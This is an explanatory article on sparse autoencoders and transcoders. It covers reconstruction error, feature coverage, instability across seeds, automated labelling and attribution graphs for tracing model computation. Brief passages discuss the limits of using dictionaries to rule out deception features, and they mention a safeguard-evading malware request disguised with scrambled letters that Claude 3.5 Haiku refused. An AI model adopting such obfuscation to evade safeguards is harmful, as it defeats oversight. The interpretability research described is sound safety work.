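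The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance at every L0 and also recovered more of the loss. O'Neill and colleagues repeated the split into linear and nonlinear parts on Gemma 2 9B. Linear formulas predicted less of the medical SAEs' errors, and the remaining error was smaller but more purely nonlinear. This fits the idea that the linear part consists largely of missing features, because a dictionary without entries for poetry or computer code has more room for medicine. But restricting an SAE to one subject doesn't solve the problem of the nonlinear part, and explaining a general-purpose model this way would take a great many SAEs.

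*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) studied an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and found that inputs unlike its training data need more active entries and often have larger reconstruction errors. An average error measured on ordinary text may therefore understate the error on unusual inputs, which are often the ones safety researchers care about.

New architectures have mostly brought benefits other than lower reconstruction error. One large benchmark compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types on two language models. At the largest dictionary size, the Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, scored best on five of eight measures, but its reconstruction error for a given number of active entries was only average. Increasing the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 entries improved reconstruction for every type.

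*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE design that saves parameters by restricting each dictionary direction to some of the activation's dimensions. In tests on a small Pythia model, its reconstruction error approached that of an ordinary SAE as the researchers relaxed this restriction, but did not fall below it.

Crosscoders, which use one dictionary for many layers, look more promising because Engels and colleagues could predict some of the error from other parts of the network. In an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of entries. But at large scales, it needed about twice as much training compute to reach the same loss. This comparison, like the benchmark, measures only the total error, so it doesn't show whether the nonlinear part shrank.

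Replacing the encoder with a step-by-step search also lowers the error, but the SAE may still miss the true features. On artificial data with known features, SAEs with this kind of encoder reconstructed activations well but were poor at finding the features. The survey attributes this to overlap between feature directions, which can let the search approximate an activation more closely without identifying what produced it.

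### Low error with the wrong dictionary

Even zero reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary is right. Suppose every activation is a multiple of (1, 0, 0), such as (6, 0, 0). A dictionary containing (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) reproduces (6, 0, 0) exactly by adding five times each vector. So does a dictionary containing (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Neither dictionary contains the direction that the activations follow. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a general version of this for TopK SAEs, in which the two dictionaries can be almost entirely at right angles to each other.

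Even on real activations, which are far more varied, an SAE can reconstruct well with dictionary entries that stay close to random directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with ones they had prevented from learning properly. In one version, they gave every dictionary entry a random direction and let training change it only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity to the original at 0.8 or more. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones, explaining 79% of the variance against 85% in the comparison the paper highlights.

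The restricted dictionaries were not purely random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still get 36% of its squared length from training. Even so, a fully trained dictionary explains only six percentage points more variance than one that had to stay near its random starting point, which is a problem for anyone who cites explained variance as evidence of meaningful features.

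Another control randomises the language model rather than the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights often get reconstruction scores similar to those for trained transformers. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing from text, so a good score alone isn't evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

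Korznikov and colleagues also tested directly whether SAEs that reconstruct activations well find the true directions, using artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. They trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, so each SAE had enough entries to represent every direction. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE found only 43% of the true directions, and the other three found between 7% and 9%. Almost all the directions they found were among the most frequent ones. Directions in a real model are unlikely to be random, as these were, so the percentages may be different there.

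## Whether a dictionary contains all the features, and whether there is one right list

Feature coverage is the share of a model's features that a dictionary contains:

feature coverage = features in the dictionary / features the model uses

Nobody knows how many features any language model uses, so nobody can calculate what share of them a dictionary contains. Reconstruction error is easy to measure but is a poor substitute, because a feature active in every sentence affects the average error far more than one active once in a billion words, while both count equally toward coverage.

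### How a low error can hide missing features

Suppose a model uses a billion features whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, a pattern familiar from word counts. The second most common feature occurs half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. The share of all occurrences that come from the *k* commonest features is then:

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000,000) ≈ (ln k + 0.58) / 21.3

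| Commonest features in the dictionary | Coverage | Share of occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 68% |
| 10 million | 1% | 78% |
| 100 million | 10% | 89% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 100% |

A dictionary of the 10 million most common features would account for 78% of occurrences but lack 99% of the features. If all features were about equally strong when active, it would also explain roughly 78% of the variance, a respectable score for an SAE.

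The table assumes a billion features and Zipf frequencies, so it shows only that a dictionary can have a good reconstruction score with very low coverage. It doesn't estimate the coverage of any real dictionary. A dictionary with complete coverage could also score poorly, because an SAE could have the right directions but give them the wrong strengths.

### London boroughs and chemical elements

A more direct test is to pick something the model can answer questions about and look for its feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* with Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Each explained at least 65% of the variance.

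They looked for a concept's feature in three steps:

1. They gave the model a prompt ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five entries most active on the last token.
2. They had Claude write an explanation of what each entry responds to.
3. A person judged whether any of the explanations specifically picked out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists" would not count, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" just would.

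Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

To find out what determines whether a concept has a feature, they then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurs in text like the SAEs' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. The larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and the frequency needed for a feature was similar in all four categories.

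About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million working entries. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working entries. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working entries to have a 50% chance of containing a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

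Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They expected that finding all the features in every layer by the same method would take much more compute than training the model had.

The borough result is good evidence that the dictionary lacks entries for many things the model has information about. It is weaker evidence that the dictionary is missing any of the model's features, because a model can represent a borough without having a separate feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. If the model represents some boroughs by such combinations, the dictionary could contain every feature involved and still have no entry for those boroughs.

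Coverage could also be worse than the test suggests. Every search began with a named concept, and nobody can search this way for a feature that represents something people have never thought of. Outsiders can't repeat the searches, because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary.

### Features that may be too rare to find

Chris Olah, one of the paper's co-authors, took the argument further in the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The dictionaries contained features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which of its streets intersect. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. Olah inferred that the model has more than a billion features, at least a hundred times the roughly 13 million found so far.

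The extra features would also be much rarer. Some might respond only to a single passage the model has memorised. Olah suggested that features this rare could be the vast majority, and that finding features below a certain frequency may be effectively impossible without a breakthrough.

The difficulty is partly the amount of text required. A feature presumably has to appear some minimum number of times in the training text for an SAE to learn it. If that number were 1,000, a feature that occurs once in ten billion tokens would require ten trillion tokens of text.

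Olah called these features the "dark matter" of neural networks. Engels and colleagues use the same term for the variance an SAE leaves unexplained, which is a different quantity. Very rare features could make up most of a model's features but hardly any of the unexplained variance.

Olah's estimate has the same weakness as the borough test, since Claude might represent a coffee shop by combining features for coffee, small businesses and a neighbourhood. Olah also presented the estimate as a preliminary idea and left open whether much more efficient methods could find the rare features. These would matter less on average because they are rarely active. But a feature that responds only to an unusual trigger phrase would also be rare, and a safety researcher might care more about it than about thousands of common features.

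### Features that miss their own concept

Even when a dictionary has an entry named after a concept, the entry may not respond to most mentions of it. The same issue of *Circuits Updates* reports a test of this. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short pieces of text for relevance to concepts that Templeton and colleagues had used as examples of clear features. They then checked whether each concept's feature was active anywhere in the most relevant pieces.

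For the three concepts with enough data (brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions), the feature was mostly inactive. The brain-science feature did not activate on a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres growing back through scar tissue, nor did the tourist-attraction feature activate on one about Angkor Wat.

Other entries covered some of the gaps. For example, one that responds to the history of tourist attractions was active in every highly relevant piece about them. Several entries may therefore together represent a broad topic, but the researchers could not account for every clear instance of a concept this way. They wrote that, in the worst case, the dictionary might be missing some of the model's information about important topics.

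*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes, objects to naming a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. According to the notes, most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature has nothing to do with the bridge, so the name gives "a false sense of security".

A count of named concepts can therefore overstate coverage. A dictionary described as having a feature for brain science may only have an entry that responds strongly to some texts about brains.

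### Splitting and absorption

Counting the features in a dictionary makes sense only if there is a definite list to count. One reason to doubt that such a list exists is feature splitting, in which a single entry in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower entries in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" entry in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. It is unclear how many San Francisco features the model itself has.

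A related problem is absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from earlier research in which a dictionary has one entry for words starting with the letter L and another for the word "lion". The general entry should be active on "lion" but may not be, because the SAE can use one fewer active entry by including the information about the letter L in the direction for "lion". Someone who looked only at the general entry would see an apparent rule about the letter L with arbitrary exceptions.

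The sparsity penalty encourages this kind of merging. With a dictionary containing the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), an activation of (1, 1) is coded as a 1 for each direction, so the entries sum to 2. If the dictionary also contains the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), a single entry of 1.41 gives the same reconstruction with a lower penalty, even though the two original directions could already describe every point in the plane.

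Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved a general version of this in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. For a feature that takes up several dimensions, adding directions can lower the penalised loss even when the dictionary already has enough to describe the feature exactly. They also proved that such a feature has to split if the SAE can use only fewer active entries than the feature has dimensions and the error must be small.

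Suppose a feature is a circle and only one dictionary entry may be active at a time. With 12 entries pointing in evenly spaced directions, the reconstruction can miss by up to 26% of the circle's radius. With 24 entries, it can miss by up to 13%, and halving the error again takes about twice as many entries. Two coordinates are enough to describe any point on the circle, so the number of entries depends on how accurate the SAE has to be, not on how many features there are.

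Dalili and Mahdavi found a real example in the language model Mistral-7B, where the months of the year form a ring. Twelve SAE entries were the main contributors to the ring. Dalili and Mahdavi then trained a different kind of SAE, whose units are small groups of directions, and two groups accounted for most of the same contribution. One of them contained the complete ring in calendar order. These SAEs also showed less absorption, but they reconstructed activations less well in comparisons on GPT-2 with matched budgets.

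### Whether larger dictionaries contain the smaller ones

If there were one right list, we might expect larger dictionaries to keep the features of smaller ones and add any that were missing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this by moving entries between SAEs of different sizes. Most of their SAEs were trained on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 entries.

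They added single entries from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error again. A lower error means the entry supplies information the smaller SAE lacked, while a higher error means the smaller SAE already represented that information and the combined SAE now includes it twice. Entries whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE usually lowered the error.

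In a comparison of SAEs with 768 and 1,536 entries, 657 of the larger SAE's entries were new in this sense. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest directions in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where that entry was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. This is direct evidence that part of a small dictionary's error comes from missing features.

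Many of the larger SAE's other entries resembled entries in the smaller SAE. Some were narrower versions of a single entry, and some resembled several entries at once. Leask and colleagues explain the second pattern with an example of coloured shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six entries, two of which activate for each picture. A larger dictionary can instead have nine entries, one for each combination such as "blue square", so that only one activates. This makes it sparser, but it no longer has separate features for blue and for square.

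To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four to describe each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original direction out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the entries of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

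The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" is not simply the sum of those parts. The remainder might be specific to Einstein, or the meta-SAE might be inaccurate. Either way, the experiment is evidence against the idea that a large enough dictionary will recover the model's basic features. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a list that is complete, unique and made of indivisible parts. They tested only two language models and no dictionaries as large as Anthropic's.

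### Dictionaries trained from different random seeds

Dictionaries of the same size also differ. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small Pythia model, with the same text in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights, was different.

An SAE's entries come in no particular order, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing their entries first. Paulo and Belrose ran a standard algorithm separately on the encoder and decoder directions to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They counted an entry as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 entries were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

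The share of unmatched entries fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the entries in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched entries were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest entry in another SAE was unrelated. A single training run therefore misses features that another run would find.

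SAEs trained with the original sparsity penalty agreed with each other much more than TopK SAEs did. Larger dictionaries, which should cover more features, agreed less.

However, two dictionaries can disagree fairly harmlessly if they describe the same space using different axes. The point (3, 4) has coordinates 3 and 4 on ordinary axes, and about 4.95 and 0.71 on axes turned by 45 degrees. Both descriptions are exact and complete. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether SAEs trained with different seeds differ in this way.

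They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each entry reappeared in the others. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5%. On average, an entry reappeared in about three-quarters of the other SAEs. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the models and dictionary sizes differed, and the test was easier because it compared only decoder directions and let several entries match the same one.

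Gerasimov and colleagues then erased four times as many unstable entries as stable ones, to make up for the unstable ones being active less often. Even so, erasing the unstable entries hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions. The explanations of unstable entries mentioned fragments of words far more often than those of stable entries did (39% against 11%).

The unstable entries, though, occupied a region of the activation space with fewer dimensions, and this region was much the same from one seed to the next. The SAEs seem to capture the same structure but divide it into different entries. Even with more training, about 8% of entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

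This makes the low overlap between seeds less worrying if the goal is to learn which regions of activation space a model uses. It helps less with counting features, because a region that can be divided in many equally good ways has no definite number of features. Gerasimov and colleagues also say their results do not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

### Similar performance from different features

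Researchers often judge an SAE by standard tests, such as how well it preserves the model's predictions or how easily they can use its entries to detect a given concept. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) examined whether SAEs with similar scores on these tests contain the same features. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million.

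Even at 5 million tokens, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the full SAEs did. One SAE on Gemma 2 2B recovered 99.3% of the loss at 5 million tokens and 99.5% at 500 million. Other scores went up and down without a clear trend. The features converged much more slowly. The table gives the share of entries that matched the 500-million-token SAE by Paulo and Belrose's strict standard.

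| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Many entries had a recognisable partner well before the two matched closely. In the BatchTopK SAE with the least data, matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions produced the same partner for 67% of entries, although few of the pairs were similar enough to count as shared. Partners can also have quite different meanings. One moderately similar pair in the ReLU SAEs consisted of an entry for medical topics and an entry for mathematical expressions and code.

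These SAEs had different amounts of training data, so the 29% doesn't measure agreement between two equally well-trained dictionaries. But the study shows that a good score on the standard tests is not evidence that someone else would find the same features.

Ghosh and colleagues also worked out when more data should lead to the same dictionary. Two of their conditions are that training finds nearly the best possible dictionary and that only one dictionary is best, apart from the order of its entries. If several are equally good, no amount of data will determine which one an SAE finds. The experiments with different seeds give some reason to think the second condition fails in practice, although the dictionaries would also differ if training got stuck at different imperfect solutions.

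### Tests where the right features are known

A researcher who has the full list of a model's features can measure exactly how many of them a dictionary contains. Such a list seems to be available for models that play board games, because a program can record what is on every square after each move. If a model tracks the board, a good dictionary should contain a feature for each type of piece on each square.

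Even a researcher who knows everything about a board game has to describe the board in the same terms as the model to check a dictionary of its features. Templeton and colleagues recall a dispute about a transformer trained on the game Othello. Researchers first looked for features such as "black has a piece here", but the model turned out to represent whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The players alternate, so a black piece switches between "mine" and "the opponent's" at every move. A dictionary with exactly the model's features would therefore have scored badly against a list written in terms of black and white.

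Artificial activations avoid this problem because the researchers choose the features themselves. In their experiment with known directions, Korznikov and colleagues directly measured low coverage despite a fairly good reconstruction score, as in the Zipf illustration.

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to test their explanation of unstable features. They built activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with eight active at a time. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They found the plane too, but their entries within it were poor matches for the 20 features and reappeared in only about a quarter of the other SAEs. A right list existed here, but the SAEs didn't recover all of it, so disagreement between seeds doesn't prove that a model has no definite features.

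Another check is whether a measure gives clearly worse scores when the SAE or the language model is random. Explained variance fails this check, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with their nearly random dictionaries.

Agreement between seeds is a better test. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed, while SAEs trained on the real GPT-2 kept a large stable group over a wide range of similarity thresholds. So if a feature reappears under a new seed, that is some evidence that it reflects something the model learned. Outsiders can run this test on any open model by training a few more SAEs, but it can't detect features that every SAE misses.

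### How researchers score the labels

A dictionary with millions of entries is too large for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. A model reads pieces of text that activate an entry and writes a short explanation of what they have in common. Researchers then score the explanation by how well it predicts when the entry will be active.

Paulo and Belrose used detection scoring. A language model gets the explanation and 200 pieces of text, half of which activate the entry, and has to say which ones do. Explanations for their 32,768-entry SAEs scored 0.72 on average, when guessing would be right half of the time. The August issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes two tests that skip the written explanation and show the model examples of activating text instead:

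- In the contrastive test, Claude sees two sentences that are as similar as possible except that one involves a certain concept, such as sarcasm or photosynthesis. The entry is active on only one of them, and Claude has to predict which.
- In the sort test, Claude sees examples for two different entries and has to decide which one a new piece of text activates.

The contrastive test is harder for a vague entry to pass, because the two sentences share most of their content. Anthropic developed it after finding that a "flower" feature, for instance, might respond to a description of one kind of flower and not another.

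Detection scores can miss this fault. If the non-activating texts are a random sample, few of them will be about brains, so a model given the label "brain science" will classify nearly all the texts correctly even if the entry stays inactive on most writing about brains. A high score shows that the entry's active texts fit the label, but not that the entry covers everything the label describes.

High scores don't show that the language model learned the feature, either. SAEs trained on the GPT-2 with random weights could still get high detection scores, so Gerasimov and colleagues warn that automatic interpretation alone would not reliably reveal the problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* had earlier reported plausible explanations for such SAEs. A likely reason is that a network with random weights still gives every token its own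 vector. An entry can therefore respond only to the word "bridge", which makes it easy to label and predict, even though the network has learned nothing about bridges.

Label scores can also improve while other measures get worse. Ghosh and colleagues chose training activations for their variety instead of at random. The label scores were higher in 79% of comparisons, but the SAEs preserved the model's predictions less well.

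The labels still help predict whether a feature is stable. In the real GPT-2, stable features had 4.5 times as many perfect detection scores as unstable ones, and GPT-5 could predict a feature's stability from its explanation alone with 88% accuracy. A label that mentions a grammatical role or a broad topic is a better sign of stability than one that mentions a fragment of a word. But a label score alone should not convince a sceptic, who would also want a random-weight control and a test of whether the feature affects the model's behaviour.

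### Using a dictionary that is neither unique nor complete

SAEs can still be useful despite these problems. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a universal list of the features a model uses. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and pick the one that suits the task.

Many claims about single features don't depend on the rest of the list. Templeton and colleagues found an entry that is active on computer functions that add numbers. When they forced it to be active on a function that multiplies, the model answered that the function gave 3 for the inputs 1 and 2, and explained that it returned their sum. This is good evidence that the entry's direction affects how the model treats addition, whether or not another dictionary would split the entry into three.

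Conclusions drawn from a dictionary can also be more stable than its individual features. *PhysSAE* (2026) applied SAEs to small networks that solve equations from physics. Matched features from SAEs with different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how causal influence is localised stayed stable across networks trained from different seeds. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends that researchers check this kind of stability directly by reporting how many matched features pass a test of their effect on the model's output, as well as how many point in similar directions.

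Researchers can also build a more reproducible dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. This dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

This defence works for claims that something is present in a model, but not for claims that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose quote the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and so check, for example, that it will never lie. If a search of the dictionary finds no active feature for deception, the feature may still be too rare for the SAE to have learned, spread over entries with other labels, or absorbed into a narrower entry that nobody examined. A single working intervention can support the claim about addition, but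 ruling out deception would require knowing how much of the model's feature set the dictionary covers, and researchers can currently measure that only for features they put in the model themselves.

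## From a list of features to an account of the computation

Even a complete dictionary for every layer of a model would not explain how the features in one layer produce the features in the next. An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network. Two such points usually have an MLP between them, and each of its neurons applies a nonlinear function to a mixture of many features.

Suppose a ReLU neuron receives +2 from feature A when A is active and −3 from feature B when B is active. If only A is active, the neuron outputs 2, and removing A lowers this to 0. If both are active, the neuron outputs 0 with or without A. A's effect on the next layer depends on B, so no single number describes the connection. A typical feature also acts through many neurons at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda argue in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that circuits of SAE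 features therefore either become too large to handle or fail to separate what a layer does on one input from what it does in general.

### Circuits of SAE features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measured the connections only on the inputs they were studying. They used SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They also kept the reconstruction errors as part of the model:

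activation = sum of active features + error

Splitting an activation this way leaves the model's output unchanged. The circuit then has feature nodes and error nodes, and the error nodes contain whatever the SAEs did not reconstruct.

To find the important nodes, Marks and colleagues compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and scored the model's preference between "is" and "are". Swapping one node at a time would take too many runs, so they estimated the effect of each swap from gradients:

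estimated effect ≈ slope of the score × (node's value on the second input − its value on the first)

They averaged the slope over ten points between the two values for better accuracy, and estimated the connections between nodes in a similar way.

About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the models' performance on subject–verb agreement. Circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes to account for half of it. Arora and colleagues later closed much of this gap by choosing different neurons. The comparison also favours features because a single error node is a whole vector and can carry any amount of unexplained information. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely reduced the model's performance, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

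Circuits small enough to read explain much less. For sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have", Marks and colleagues labelled a Pythia circuit of 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21, which means it accounts for only about a fifth of the behaviour. The circuit plausibly works by two routes. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb. In the other, features that detect the end of the clause help carry this information past "the teacher sees".

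### Faithfulness scores from 0.07 to 3.48

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) applied the same method to sentences that can mislead a reader. "The guitarist knew the song" could end there or continue with "was too long". "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma or with "was". They looked for the features that determine which continuation a model prefers, and measured how much of the logit difference between the two continuations each circuit reproduced.

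| Start of the sentence | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| "The guitarist knew the song" | 0.20 (155 features) | 0.07 (179 features) |
| "After the politician signed the bill" | 3.48 (65 features) | 0.23 (182 features) |

As with the indirect-object circuit, a score above 1 means that the circuit favours one continuation more strongly than the whole model does, usually because it lacks features that push the other way. Suppose a model's features push towards one continuation with a total strength of 5 and towards the other with a total strength of 4, a difference of 1. A circuit that includes all of the first group, but features with a total strength of only 1.5 from the second, has a difference of 3.5 and so scores 3.5.

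Hanna and Mueller give this explanation for their score of 3.48, and the score did move unevenly towards 1 as they added features. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and thousands in Gemma, too many to label by hand. The score is also an average of ratios over only 24 sentences of each type, so a few extreme values can distort it.

Their evidence about individual features is much better. In Pythia, they turned up the subject detectors, turned off the object detectors, and adjusted the features that mark the end of a clause. This reversed the model's preference on sentences like the one about the politician. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held on a larger set of nearly 8,000 such sentences. A circuit can therefore contain correctly labelled features and still be a poor account of the whole computation.

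### Transcoders

A transcoder is a network that predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. An SAE, by contrast, reconstructs its own input. Each transcoder feature has an input direction, which determines when it is active, and an output direction, which it adds to the residual stream.

Replacing the MLPs with transcoders removes the neurons that made connections depend on context. If we leave aside attention and normalisation, the effect of an earlier feature *s* on the input of a later feature *t* is:

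effect of s on t = activation of s × (output direction of s · input direction of t)

The product in brackets depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

These fixed connections could in principle describe a model's computation on all inputs, but in practice they are hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found that many strong connections join features that are never active together, so these connections never affect the output. The connections were easier to interpret when the researchers kept only features active on two-digit addition. For example, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 promotes answers that end in 5. For most other behaviours,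 the researchers studied one prompt at a time.

### From a prompt to an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They call the model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs a replacement model.

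The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts whose next token the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text should be higher. A later paper, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), reports 98.7% agreement between a 0.6-billion-parameter model and its replacement, but on prompts written for a study of memory.

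A replacement model that is wrong half of the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt. They build an attribution graph in six steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the output of every MLP.
2. Run the transcoder in place of the MLPs, holding the recorded attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. At every layer and token position, add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version.
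3. Create a node for each prompt token, active feature, error and likely output token.
4. Calculate the direct effect of each node on each later one. With attention and normalisation fixed, these effects simply add up to the input of each feature.
5. Keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and the connections that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the connections.
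6. Label the remaining features, mostly by hand, and group those that play similar roles.

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph for this prompt has three main routes. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these promote "DAG".

After step 2, the added errors guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence for the graph.

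Many graphs are also uninformative. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, without a fixed standard that an outsider could apply.

### Errors and fixed attention

An error node affects later nodes but has no inputs, so researchers cannot trace a graph back past it. Ameisen and colleagues describe a malware request disguised with scrambled letters and capitals. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training, and prompts written to evade a model's safeguards are often unusual in the same way.

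Fixing the attention patterns also hides why the model attends to particular tokens. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output, but it does not show that an induction head attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it, which is the main step in the mechanism. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt and left out how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where such omissions made their graphs "essentially useless".

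Researchers could also describe attention in terms of features. In a July 2025 note, Anthropic researchers expressed an induction head's matching rule this way: if the current token has feature X, the head looks for a position whose previous token had feature X. A general method would have to consider every pair of features at the two positions, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

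### Scoring a graph

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from errors. The calculation ignores whether each connection is positive or negative, and scales the connections into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the table of these scaled connections, the total influence along paths of every length is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through features. The completeness score is a weighted average, across nodes, of the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from errors. Nodes with more influence on the output get more weight.

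Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error. The feature gets half of its input from the prompt's tokens and half from another error. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. The completeness score is a weighted average of the shares of input that don't come from errors, which are 0.8 for the output and 0.5 for the feature. If the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, the score is (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or about 0.67.

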